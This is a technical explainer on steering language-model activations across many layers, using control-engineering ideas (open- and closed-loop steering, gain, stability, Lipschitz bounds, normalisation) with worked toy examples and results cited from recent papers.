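# Open-loop and closed-loop steering of activations across the layers of a language model

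## Steering a language model layer by layer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model processes a text, an experimenter adds a chosen vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally, and the rest of the computation uses the altered numbers. Researchers have used the technique to make models less toxic, more truthful, or either more or less likely to refuse requests. The simplest version alters one layer. Many recent methods alter several layers or all of them, so a change made at one layer passes through later layers that are also altered.

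Changes made at several layers might grow, level off, or disappear in later layers. It might also help to measure the activation during the run and adjust the steering accordingly. Steering researchers describe both matters with terms borrowed from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots. These terms help in deciding what to measure, but they are not evidence that a language model behaves like a thermostat.

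### The residual stream and normalisation

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The vector for a token at layer k is its activation, h_k. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes a contribution and adds it:

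h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(Norm(h_k))

Here F_k stands for the layer's attention and MLP together, and Norm is a rescaling step. The activation at any depth is therefore the embedding plus every contribution so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, which matters for steering. They also saw hints of such removal in some MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that a neuron responding to a pattern subtracts that pattern from the stream.

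RMSNorm, the common form of normalisation, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) come out the same. A layer's output therefore depends almost entirely on the activation's direction rather than its length. But that output is added to the residual stream without being rescaled, and the activation there tends to grow longer with depth as outputs accumulate. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out that the same update can turn a short activation substantially and barely turn a long one. For example, adding (1, 0) turns (3, 4) by about 8 degrees but (30, 40) by less than 1.

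The size of a steering push can mean its absolute length or its length relative to the stream, and published pushes differ enormously in relative length. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) cites a push with nearly ten times the norm of the stream it was added to. The same paper reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, the largest push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 points was 1% of the stream's norm.

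### Computing and adding a steering vector

Most steering vectors are differences in means. The experimenter collects texts that show a property and texts that lack it, records the model's activations at a layer on both sets, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used about 700 contrasting pairs and took the activation at the last token of each prompt.

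Suppose activations had only two entries. Two polite texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two rude ones give (1, 4) and (1, 8). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 6), and their difference is u = (3, −4), a vector of length 5 that points from rude to polite. Dividing u by its length gives the direction v = (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying each entry of an activation by the matching entry of v and adding the products gives a score. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) calls this score the feature strength. The polite average has strength 0.8 and the rude average −4.2.

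Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (2, 5), with strength −2.8. Adding u gives (5, 1), with strength 2.2, well past the polite average. Another prompt produces (0, 8), with strength −6.4, and adding u gives (3, 4), with strength −1.4, which falls short of that average. The fixed vector raised the strength by 5 in both cases. In practice experimenters multiply u by a coefficient that they tune by trial and error, but any single coefficient changes the strength by the same amount for every prompt.

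The output also depends on more than the score at the steered layer. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is applied to and on the computation that follows. In *TopoSteer*, a vector for conscientiousness had almost no effect in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and helped at layer 15. At some other layers, it made the model worse than it was without steering.

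### Terms from control engineering

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of a standard textbook, uses a car's cruise control to explain feedback. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. The driver's target speed, 65 mph, is the setpoint. The hill is a disturbance, which is something that the controller does not choose but that affects the speed.

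An open-loop cruise controller calculates that a car needs 6.5 degrees of throttle to travel at 65 mph, and applies them without measuring the speed. The car holds 65 mph on a level road but slows to 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller measures the speed and sets the throttle, in degrees, to 10 times the shortfall in mph. This multiplier is its gain. The same hill now slows the car by only 0.05 mph. However, even on a level road the car settles at about 64.4 mph, because the controller would apply no throttle if the shortfall were zero. The remaining gap is called the steady-state error. Raising the gain shrinks it, but too high a gain makes the loop unstable, as when a public-address system squeals.

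Boyd's Stanford lecture slides, *Feedback control systems*, describe a heated plate whose controller starts from the open-loop setting and corrects it in proportion to the measured error. This correction divides the open-loop error by one plus the product of the controller's gain and the plate's response to heating. One drawback Boyd notes is that a closed-loop system reacts to sensor faults, which don't affect an open-loop system. Engineers call a loop stable when "bounded disturbances give bounded errors" (FBSwiki, *Introduction*).

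To carry this over to a language model, let depth play the part of time:

h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(Norm(h_k)) + u_k

The activation h_k is the state of the system and the steering vector u_k is the input. The setpoint is a target for the activation, often a target feature strength. A disturbance is anything that moves the activation away from the value the designer calculated, such as an unusual prompt or, in the work of Skifstad and colleagues, the error from treating a layer as linear. "Gain" can also describe a layer, where it means how far the output moves per unit of steering, like the car's 10 mph per degree.

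The comparison with a car is imperfect in some ways. Each layer has its own weights, whereas a car stays the same machine from one second to the next. A car also has time to settle, but a stack of layers ends after a few dozen steps, so a correction near the top has few layers left in which to take effect, and the activations may never reach a steady state. The model also runs through the whole stack again for each new token, which adds a second, slower timescale.

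### Fixed, sequentially estimated and measured vectors

Discussions of multi-layer steering often run together three designs, and the word "feedback" has been attached to more than one of them.

Independent estimation is the oldest method and takes the least compute. The experimenter runs the unsteered model once on the example texts and computes every layer's vector from the recorded activations. Activation Addition (ActAdd) works this way. When several vectors are added together, however, the layer 2 vector doesn't account for the steering at layer 1. In the toy example, a push of 5 at layer 1 lifts the average rude prompt to the polite average. If the residual stream passes that change on unchanged, the gap at layer 2 is already closed, and the precomputed vector pushes the average rude prompt 5 past the polite average.

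Sequential estimation is meant to deal with this. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) estimate the first layer's intervention, apply it while running the examples again to estimate the second, and repeat this for each later layer. Whether the second vector in the toy example then shrinks to zero depends on which examples receive the earlier intervention. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the earlier vectors only to the unwanted examples, which does close the gap. The formal definition by Rodríguez and colleagues applies the earlier interventions to both groups. A constant shift then moves both averages equally and cancels in the subtraction, except for whatever the intervening layers did to it. *LinEAS* (2025) describes the sequential approach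 as a partial solution and trains the interventions for all layers jointly.

Both of these designs fix the vectors before the user's prompt arrives. A closed-loop method instead computes the vector during the run, from the activation it measures. With the polite average's strength of 0.8 as the setpoint, it brings the prompt at (2, 5) to 0.8 by adding 3.6 units along v, or (2.16, −2.88). It brings the prompt at (0, 8) to the same strength by adding 7.2 units, or (4.32, −5.76).

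Steering is closed-loop if the injected vector would have been different had the same prompt produced a different activation at this layer, with everything else the same. Otherwise, it is open-loop.

| Design | What determines the vector | Would it change with this prompt's activation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimation | Example texts run through the unsteered model | No | ActAdd |
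| Sequential estimation | Example texts run with earlier interventions on | No | Mean-AcT |
| Closed loop | The activation measured in the current run | Yes | Activation-LQR |

Mean-AcT is the constant-shift method of Rodríguez and colleagues, and Activation-LQR is the controller of Skifstad and colleagues.

The test classifies some methods differently than their names suggest. Linear-AcT, which is related to Mean-AcT, multiplies each entry of the activation by a factor and adds a constant. The experimenter estimates the factors sequentially and in advance, but the resulting shift depends on the activation wherever the factor differs from one, so Linear-AcT counts as closed-loop. Directional ablation is also closed-loop because it subtracts whatever component the activation has along a given direction. PID steering is open-loop by this test because its vectors do not change with the prompt.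 Its developers call it closed-loop, while Skifstad and colleagues call it "effectively" open-loop.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies steering methods by how much each depends on the current activation. The paper uses a cap, which leaves an activation alone while its strength along a direction is below a threshold and subtracts only the excess above it. The classification also includes intermediate cases such as conditional activation steering, a limited form of feedback that compares the prompt's activation with a reference direction once to decide whether to apply a fixed vector for the entire response.

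Passing the test says nothing about quality. A rule can respond to the activation and still push it the wrong way.

### Compounding, saturation and self-correction

Running one prompt with and without steering, then subtracting the activations at every layer, shows how changes made at several layers combine. In a crude model, each of four layers multiplies the difference it receives by a fixed factor, and the experimenter then adds a push of 1. With a factor of 1.5, the difference after each layer is 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1. With a factor of 1, the pushes add up to 4. With a factor of 0.5, the difference is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and it never passes 2 however many more layers are steered.

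*Compounding* means that the difference grows larger than the sum of the pushes, as it does with the factor of 1.5. *Saturation* means that each increase in steering adds less effect. To detect it, one raises the strength or the number of steered layers and checks whether the effect levels off. To detect *self-correction*, one instead pushes once, leaves the later layers alone, and checks whether their contributions cancel the difference. In the crude model with a factor of 0.5, a single push of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

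The last two have the same cause in that model, a factor below one, but in a real network one can occur without the other. If steering has already cut toxic output to nearly nothing, a further push cannot cut it much more, whatever the layers do, so a flat curve of outcomes is weak evidence that the layers are counteracting the push. Dilution can also mislead, because the residual stream can grow while the difference keeps its full length. The difference's relative size then falls even though no layer has undone anything. Measurements of self-correction therefore need both the absolute and the relative size of the difference, and preferably also its component along the original push, since the difference can grow overall while the steered property fades.

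### Reaching the target and keeping the model intact

Steering a model's activations strongly enough will stop it from writing insults, because it will no longer be able to write coherent sentences. Researchers therefore report at least two kinds of result from steering trials, one for the targeted behaviour and one for the rest of the model's behaviour.

To measure toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection known to draw out toxic text, and had a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa label the continuations. The measured rate depends heavily on the judge, so changes under one judge are more informative than the percentages themselves. The classifier marked 4.17% of the unsteered output of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as toxic, while a Llama model used as a judge marked 13.42%.

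Perplexity, the usual check on fluency, measures how improbable a text is to a language model. A value of 9 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Some trials measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia sentences, to see whether steering has damaged its predictions. Others use a separate model, often Mistral-7B, to measure the perplexity of what the steered model wrote. Values from different papers are not directly comparable. By the second method, unsteered Gemma-2-2B scores 6.68 in one of these studies and 8.95 in the other. Repetitive text can have a misleadingly low perplexity, so Skifstad and colleagues also measure the variety of words and phrases.

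For general ability, both groups use MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt.

Two trials of ActAdd on Gemma-2-2B show why toxicity should be reported alongside MMLU accuracy and perplexity. In the trial by Skifstad and colleagues, ActAdd cut toxicity from 4.16% to 1.10% (with a spread of 1.80 points across runs), but MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 35.8% and perplexity rose from 8.95 to 11.42. In the trial by Rodríguez and colleagues, toxicity fell only from 4.17% to 3.96%, and MMLU accuracy was 53.0%, against 53.1% without steering. The set-ups were not identical, but the most likely reason for the different results is how each group chose the steering strength. Skifstad and colleagues tuned mainly for low toxicity and varied output, while Rodríguez and colleagues accepted only strengths that raised perplexity on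 Wikipedia by less than one point. If one steering method is allowed to degrade the model more than another, a comparison on toxicity alone can favour either.

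## What stability theory says about stacked interventions

The total effect of interventions at many layers depends on how each later layer transforms a change in its input. Stability theory derives this effect from assumptions about the layers, showing which layer properties make interventions compound or fade and when feedback helps. Whether a trained model has those properties is outside the theory's scope, and some of its best-known tests give wrong results when every layer is different.

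### The error recursion

Run one prompt with steering and once more without it. The steered activations follow the rule given earlier, h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(Norm(h_k)) + u_k, and the unsteered activations, written g_k, follow the same rule without u_k. Subtracting the two rules gives one for the deviation e_k = h_k − g_k:

e_{k+1} = e_k + [F_k(Norm(g_k + e_k)) − F_k(Norm(g_k))] + u_k

The bracket is the layer's reaction, meaning the change in its contribution that the deviation causes. For a small deviation the reaction is nearly linear, so a matrix D_k multiplied by e_k approximates it. Write A_k = I + D_k, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Then A_k is the layer's Jacobian, and

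e_{k+1} = A_k e_k + u_k + w_k

The term w_k is whatever the linear approximation misses, so the equation is exact. (Attention mixes tokens, so strictly e_k stacks the deviations of all the tokens and A_k is correspondingly large. The algebra is the same.)

Both runs start from the same embedding, so e_0 = 0. Three layers give

e_3 = A_2 A_1 (u_0 + w_0) + A_2 (u_1 + w_1) + (u_2 + w_2)

and N layers give

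e_N = sum over k of A_{N−1} A_{N−2} ⋯ A_{k+1} (u_k + w_k)

The final shift in activations is the sum of the injections, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later layers. The first injection is therefore transformed by every layer after it, and only the last arrives unchanged.

If the w terms are negligible, the pushes do not interact, so a push at layer 3 moves the output by the same amount whether or not the experimenter also steers layer 10. The pushes interact only through w_k, because earlier pushes move the activation away from the point where the linear approximation holds. The experimenter can check for interaction without computing Jacobians by steering each layer alone, adding up the shifts, and comparing the sum with the shift from steering all the layers together.

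The linear approximation is good for tiny deviations. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) perturbed a token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the middle layers, the deviation scaled with the initial perturbation to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact linearity would give 1. Steering vectors are much larger than these perturbations, so the result does not show that w_k is negligible in steering.

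### One factor for every layer

The earlier crude model replaces the activation with one number and uses the same factor, now called a, at every layer. If we ignore w_k and add a push of 1 at each of 30 layers, the final deviation is 1 + a + a² + … + a²⁹, which is about 66 for a = 1.05, exactly 30 for a = 1 and about 5 for a = 0.8.

The value of a determines which layers contribute most to the final deviation. With a = 1.05, the first ten pushes account for half of it. With a = 0.8, they account for 1% and the last ten for 89%, so an experimenter could stop steering the first 20 layers and lose only 11% of the deviation.

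Now let a controller choose the push. Call the strength x, suppose it would be 0 without steering, and set the target r to 5. At each layer the controller adds u = K(r − x), where K is its gain, so

x_{k+1} = a x_k + K(r − x_k) = (a − K) x_k + K r

The value stops changing at x = K r / (1 − a + K). With K = 0.5, it gets within 1% of that level in eight layers or fewer for all three factors.

The fair comparison is with a tuned fixed push. A designer who believes a = 1 would add 1/6 at each of the 30 layers, which reaches exactly 5 if the belief is right.

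| Factor a | Fixed push of 1 | Fixed push of 1/6 | Feedback, K = 0.5, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 66.4 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 30 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Feedback narrows the spread a great deal, but it leaves a steady-state error unless a is exactly 1. At a = 0.8 and a strength of 3.57, each layer removes 0.71. The controller measures a gap of 1.43 to the target and adds half of it, 0.71, so the strength doesn't change. At a = 1.05, the strength settles above the target, where the controller subtracts just enough to cancel the layer's growth.

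The maximum gain K depends on a, because the strength settles only if the multiplier a − K lies between −1 and 1. With a = 1.05 and K = 2.1, the multiplier is −1.05, so each correction overshoots by slightly more than the error it was meant to remove. The strength runs 10.5, −0.5, 11.1, −1.1 and so on, reaching 26.2 at layer 29 and −17.0 at layer 30.

Some of this trouble arises because the controller here measures the strength before a layer and adds its push after it, so its information is one layer old. A controller that measures and corrects at the same point can correct the whole error at once. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, used this kind of controller in image classifiers. Before each layer, it moves the activation towards a surface fitted to normal activations, with a penalty on large corrections. In one dimension, with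 a target value r instead of the surface, minimising their objective at a single layer gives the correction u = (r − x)/(1 + c), where c is the weight of the penalty. The gain, 1/(1 + c), is never above 1, so the correction cannot overshoot. However, their controller was designed to return disturbed activations to normal, whereas steering usually tries to move activations somewhere else.

The one-number model also leaves out differences between layers and between directions. No real model has the same factor at every layer. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, a perturbation grew, levelled off and then shrank. A controller that measures one direction changes the multiplier only along that direction. The rest of the deviation still evolves according to A_k, and later layers can map part of it back onto the measured direction.

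### Worst-case bounds

If the factors are unknown, one can try to bound them. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Let L_k be this constant for layer k's contribution. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the two rules needed here. A residual layer has a constant of at most 1 + L_k, and a stack of layers has a constant of at most the product of the layers' constants. A push u_k therefore moves the final activation by at most its own length times (1 + L_{k+1})(1 + L_{k+2}) ⋯ (1 + L_{N−1}).

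This bound holds for pushes of any size, with no linear approximation, but it is usually far too large. If L_k = 0.2 in the one-number model, the factor a can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, so thirty unit pushes can total anywhere from about 5 to 1,182. The bound is 1,182 in every case because it depends only on how strongly a layer reacts, not on whether the reaction opposes or reinforces the deviation. Since 1 + L_k is never below 1, a bound of this form cannot show that a push fades.

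The bound is also loose because it adds up the largest possible effect of every route a change can take, as though all these effects pointed the same way. For two layers, the product expands to 1 + L_1 + L_2 + L_1 L_2, with one term for each route: past both layers along the residual stream, through only one of them, or through both. Thirty layers have more than a billion routes.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained the weights of a 145-million-parameter transformer throughout training so that they could compute a bound on the whole network's sensitivity. With the bound held below 10, the model predicted 21% of next tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of that model's activations was 160. A network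 operating near that worst case would be unlikely to produce such small activations, although activation size is not a measure of sensitivity.

Farid (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, estimating the most that each layer, and the whole stack, can stretch a small perturbation. In Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, the figures imply that the stack stretches its most sensitive direction about a thousandfold, whereas multiplying the maximum for each layer would give tens of trillions. Training widened this gap by making the individual layers much more sensitive and the stack only slightly more so. The figures are rough because Farid used eight prompts of 16 tokens, but a gap of ten orders of magnitude is large enough to tolerate that imprecision.

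Lipschitz constants also limit how much of a deviation a layer can remove. If L_k is below 1, at least a fraction 1 − L_k of any deviation remains after the layer, so only a layer with a constant of 1 or more can remove one completely. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) cites a related theorem that a layer with a constant below 1 is invertible, which means its input can always be recovered from its output.

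### Attention and bounded inputs

For attention, L_k may not exist. Kim and colleagues proved that the standard form, dot-product attention, has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens, and the weights depend on products between vectors. For example, suppose three tokens have one-dimensional activations 0, s and −s, and all the weight matrices are 1. The token at 0 has a product of 0 with every token, so it weights them equally and its output is 0. If its activation increases slightly, the weights shift towards s. A larger s makes them shift faster, and also moves the average further for the same shift. The output changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so the rate has no upper bound.

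A constant bounds attention's sensitivity to changes in its inputs if those inputs stay within a fixed range. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that normalisation keeps them in such a range in practice, because its parameters limit the length of the vectors attention receives. They proved that the constant then grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. On real text in the older language models BERT and GPT-2, it grew more like the fourth root, although they could construct inputs that reached the square root. A text 16 times as long would therefore roughly double attention's sensitivity in ordinary use and quadruple it at worst. The review by Luo and colleagues lists other local bounds, including one by Yudin and colleagues that gets smaller as each token's attention concentrates on a single other token.

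Normalisation has a weak point of its own: if the activation is close to zero, a tiny change can reverse its direction.

Bounded inputs also limit what a layer can add. If its contribution never exceeds some length B_k, two contributions never differ by more than 2B_k, and

length of e_{k+1} ≤ length of e_k + 2B_k + length of u_k

A deviation of any size can therefore gain only a limited amount per layer. It can grow exponentially only while it is small compared with the layers' contributions, so a growth factor of 1.05 per layer applies just to small deviations.

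A very large intervention does a different kind of damage by dominating the residual stream. The normalised activation then points in almost the same direction whatever the prompt was, so later layers receive little information about the prompt.

### A fixed push in a growing stream

Normalisation also alters small pushes before they reach attention or the MLP. Jaca and colleagues write out the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which removes the part of a perturbation that lies along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's root mean square. If the activation is (3, 4) and the push is (1, 0), the component along the activation has length 0.6 and is removed. The sideways component has length 0.8, and dividing it by the root mean square of 3.5 leaves 0.23. For the activation (30, 40), the same push leaves 0.023. A small push exactly along the activation stays in the residual stream and makes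 the activation longer, but it has almost no effect on what later layers contribute.

The matrix D_k therefore contains a factor of one over the activation's size. If activations grow with depth and the layers stay equally sensitive to their normalised inputs, D_k shrinks and A_k approaches the identity, so late layers pass a deviation on mostly unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found this trend in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, where they computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size. In Llama, the size of D_k relative to A_k fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth.

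The faster the stream grows, the smaller a push becomes relative to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the simplest case, in which the contributions all have length 1 and unrelated directions, so the stream has length √k after k layers. A unit push is then half as long as the stream at layer 4 and a fifth as long at layer 25. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports much faster, roughly exponential growth, from 9.26 to 941.86 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The paper assigns the second figure to layer 31, but the model has only 16 layers, so these numbers may be unreliable. With hundredfold growth, a push that starts at 10% of the stream's length and keeps its own length ends at 0.1%.

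Some designers now keep the stream from growing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that divides the running sum by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. If the sublayers do not react to a push added at the 10th sublayer, this rule halves its length by the 40th. The push shrinks while the stream stays level, so its size relative to the stream falls just as it would in a stream growing like √k.

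Pushes stacked across layers are diluted less than a single push. The total length of pushes in one direction grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the total length of unrelated contributions grows only with the square root of that number. With contributions of length 1 and a push of 0.1 at every layer, the total push is 10% of the unsteered stream's length after one layer and 55% after thirty. If the stream grows exponentially, this trend reverses, and the early pushes count for very little by the end.

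### Residual networks as differential equations

Another line of theory treats depth literally as time. Euler's method tracks a quantity y that changes at a rate f(y) by repeatedly adding h·f(y), where h is a small step length. A residual layer has the same form, and *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) uses this to apply stability conditions from differential equations to networks.

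Stability depends partly on the eigenvalues of f's Jacobian. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it does not change, and complex eigenvalues correspond to rotations. In the continuous version, the network is stable if no eigenvalue λ has a positive real part and the weights change slowly enough with depth. Discrete layers also require |1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

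Haber and Ruthotto illustrate this with ten identical layers, activations of two numbers and h = 0.1. When both eigenvalues are 2, nearby activations diverge. When both are −2, all activations shrink towards zero and the differences between inputs disappear. When the eigenvalues are i and −i, the activations rotate and keep their distances. Haber and Ruthotto recommend this case because the network loses no information. Strictly, the rotation fails the discrete condition, since the absolute value of 1 + 0.1i is 1.005, but over ten layers the activations grow by only about 5%, which is small enough to ignore.

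A transformer layer corresponds to h = 1. An eigenvalue of −0.2 then gives a factor of 0.8, and one of −2.05 gives −1.05, the same overshoot as in the controller with too high a gain. The requirement that weights change slowly is harder to meet, because each transformer layer has its own weights. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the directions that a layer writes most strongly with those to which the next layer is most sensitive, and found that they overlap at or near chance level.

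Some networks have a stability guarantee that doesn't require slow change from layer to layer. *Connections between Numerical Algorithms for PDEs and Neural Networks* (2021) proves that residual networks with a particular symmetric structure and a limited step size never increase the length of their signal, regardless of depth. Ordinary attention and MLP layers don't have that symmetry.

### Why single-layer eigenvalues mislead

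In a two-layer example, layer A turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y), and layer B turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Both eigenvalues of each layer are 0.5, which suggests that deviations shrink.

Repeating A eventually shrinks the deviation. Starting from (0, 1), its length first roughly doubles, to 2.06, then falls to 2.02, 1.51, 1.00, 0.63 and continues down. Alternating B and A makes the deviation grow. B turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 2), and A turns that into (4.25, 1). After two more layers the deviation is about (19.1, 4.5), and after thirty layers in total its length is close to 6 billion.

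Judging layers separately by their eigenvalues can also make a stable stack look unstable. Suppose one layer doubles x and divides y by ten, and the next divides x by ten and doubles y. Each layer has an eigenvalue of 2, but together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length.

A and B are non-normal matrices, which means that they do not have a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Such a matrix can stretch some vectors by far more than any of its eigenvalues. The most it can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, which is 2.12 for both A and B. Multiplying the two worst cases gives 4.49, which is exactly the growth over each pair of layers, because B's most stretched output is the vector that A stretches most. When successive layers do not line up like this, as in the models that Fernando and Guitchounts measured, the product greatly overestimates the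 growth.

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested how much the non-normal part matters in trained models. They split each layer's Jacobian into a part that holds the eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, deleted the remainder, and multiplied the Jacobians together again. Every layer kept its eigenvalues, but the size of the product changed by several orders of magnitude. In Llama, the product's effective rank, which measures how many directions carry most of the stretching, rose from about 7 to 45 out of 4,096. Finding out what happens to a push therefore requires computing the product for the whole stack or sending a perturbation through it.

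### Contraction and input-to-state stability

A condition on singular values does carry over from single layers to a stack. If every layer shrinks every small deviation to at most a fraction c of its length, with c below 1, then N layers shrink it to at most c^N of its length, a property called contraction. If no push is longer than U, the total deviation cannot exceed U/(1 − c), which is 5U when c = 0.8. The condition can also use a measure of distance other than ordinary length, as long as every layer uses the same one.

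A working language model almost certainly can't contract in every direction. Thirty layers with c = 0.8 would shrink the differences between prompts, along with the effect of steering, to about a thousandth of their original size, and the model would have to compute its answer from what was left. Haber and Ruthotto give a similar example, in which all activations drift to zero. Contraction is more plausible along some directions, or within a region around normal activations.

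Input-to-state stability is a guarantee about disturbances. It says that the error stays below the sum of two terms, one that starts at the size of the initial error and fades, and one that depends only on the largest disturbance. In the one-number model with multiplier m, this reads

|error after N layers| ≤ |m|^N · |initial error| + W/(1 − |m|)

where W is the largest disturbance and |m| is below 1. Suppose that each layer adds a disturbance of up to 0.1. Without feedback and with a = 1, these can accumulate to 3 over thirty layers. With K = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5 and they never add up to more than 0.2. For a = 1.05 the figures are 6.6 and 0.22. The propositions about PID steering and the tracking bound for Activation-LQR belong to this general family of guarantees. None of them implies that the error goes to zero: the steady-state error in the one-number model remains even if W is 0.

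In a language model, the main difficulty is bounding w_k. The theorem treats disturbances as external, but the linear approximation's error depends on how far steering has already moved the activation. Applying the theorem therefore requires showing that w_k stays below W within some region and that the controller keeps the activation inside that region. Counting a layer's entire reaction as disturbance would avoid the approximation, and normalisation would keep that disturbance below 2B_k. With K = 0.5, however, the guarantee would then allow an error of four times the largest contribution any layer can make, which is too loose to be useful.

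### Guarantees over a few dozen layers

Asymptotic results describe what happens as the number of layers grows without limit. Language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, as Farid notes, so notions such as attractors need finite-time versions. In the one-number model with a push of 1 per layer, a = 0.99 is stable and the deviation approaches 100, while a = 1.01 is unstable and the deviation grows without limit. After 30 layers, however, the deviations are 26 and 35, respectively. If every layer in a finite stack has a Lipschitz constant, bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, but the error bound may be 10²⁶⁴ times the disturbance.

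For feedback, the number of remaining layers matters as much as stability. With a = 1, a controller with K = 0.05 is stable and closes 5% of the remaining gap at each layer, so 21% of the original gap is left after thirty layers. If it starts only five layers before the end, 77% is left. A controller with K = 0.5 leaves 3% after five layers.

The strength at the output also depends on where the steering stops. Suppose the controller with K = 0.5 and r = 5 acts on the first 20 layers of a 30-layer stack but not on the last ten. At layer 20 the strengths are 5.6, 5.0 and 3.6 for a = 1.05, 1 and 0.8. At the output they are 9.0, 5.0 and 0.4. The feedback held the strength near its target while it acted, but the Jacobians of the ten unsteered layers then multiplied that strength.

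## Measuring how one perturbation travels through the layers

To find out whether a perturbation grows or fades in a trained model, an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without it and compare the activations at each layer. This does not identify why the perturbation grew or faded, and the result may not hold for other kinds of perturbation, larger ones, several at once, or other models. The result also depends on how the experimenter measures the difference, because a perturbation can grow by one measure while it fades by another.

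### One perturbation, five measures

Suppose activations have three entries, and the experimenter adds (0, 2, 0) to an activation of (10, 0, 0). Some layers later, the unsteered activation is (100, 0, 0) and the deviation is (0, 1, 4). The steered concept lies along the second entry at the early layer and along the third at the later one.

| Measure | At the injection | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
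| Absolute distance (length of the deviation) | 2 | 4.1 | Doubles |
| Relative distance (as a share of the unsteered activation's length) | 20% | 4.1% | Falls by four fifths |
| Cosine between steered and unsteered activations | 0.981 | 0.999 | Returns towards 1 |
| Projection on the injected direction | 2 | 1 | Halves |
| Projection on the concept's direction at that layer | 2 | 4 | Doubles |

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a small sideways deviation, 1 minus the cosine is about half the square of the relative distance, so the fading looks greater when measured by the cosine. Here the relative distance falls to about a fifth of its starting value, and 1 minus the cosine falls to about a twenty-third.

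Trained models show both the growth and the rotation that this example assumes. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the stream in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, gets about 4.5% longer at each layer, or roughly eight times longer over the whole stack. A deviation that no layer changes therefore ends at about an eighth of its original size relative to the stream. Growth can also inflate measurements. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the projection on a trait's direction rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 27, mostly because the stream grows. As a share of the stream's length, the projection is 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24.

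*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measures how steering directions for the same property rotate across the layers of four models. The cosine between directions two layers apart is about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it is close to that of random directions. (Directions for a risk-taking persona are an exception and stay similar across 14 to 16 layers.) A projection on a fixed direction can therefore fall almost to zero while the concept persists.

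Projecting the deviation onto each layer's own direction helps only if the deviation takes on that direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning and found that the shift caused by an early vector did not take on the direction of the vector trained for a later layer. An experimenter measuring only along the later vector could miss much of the early vector's effect.

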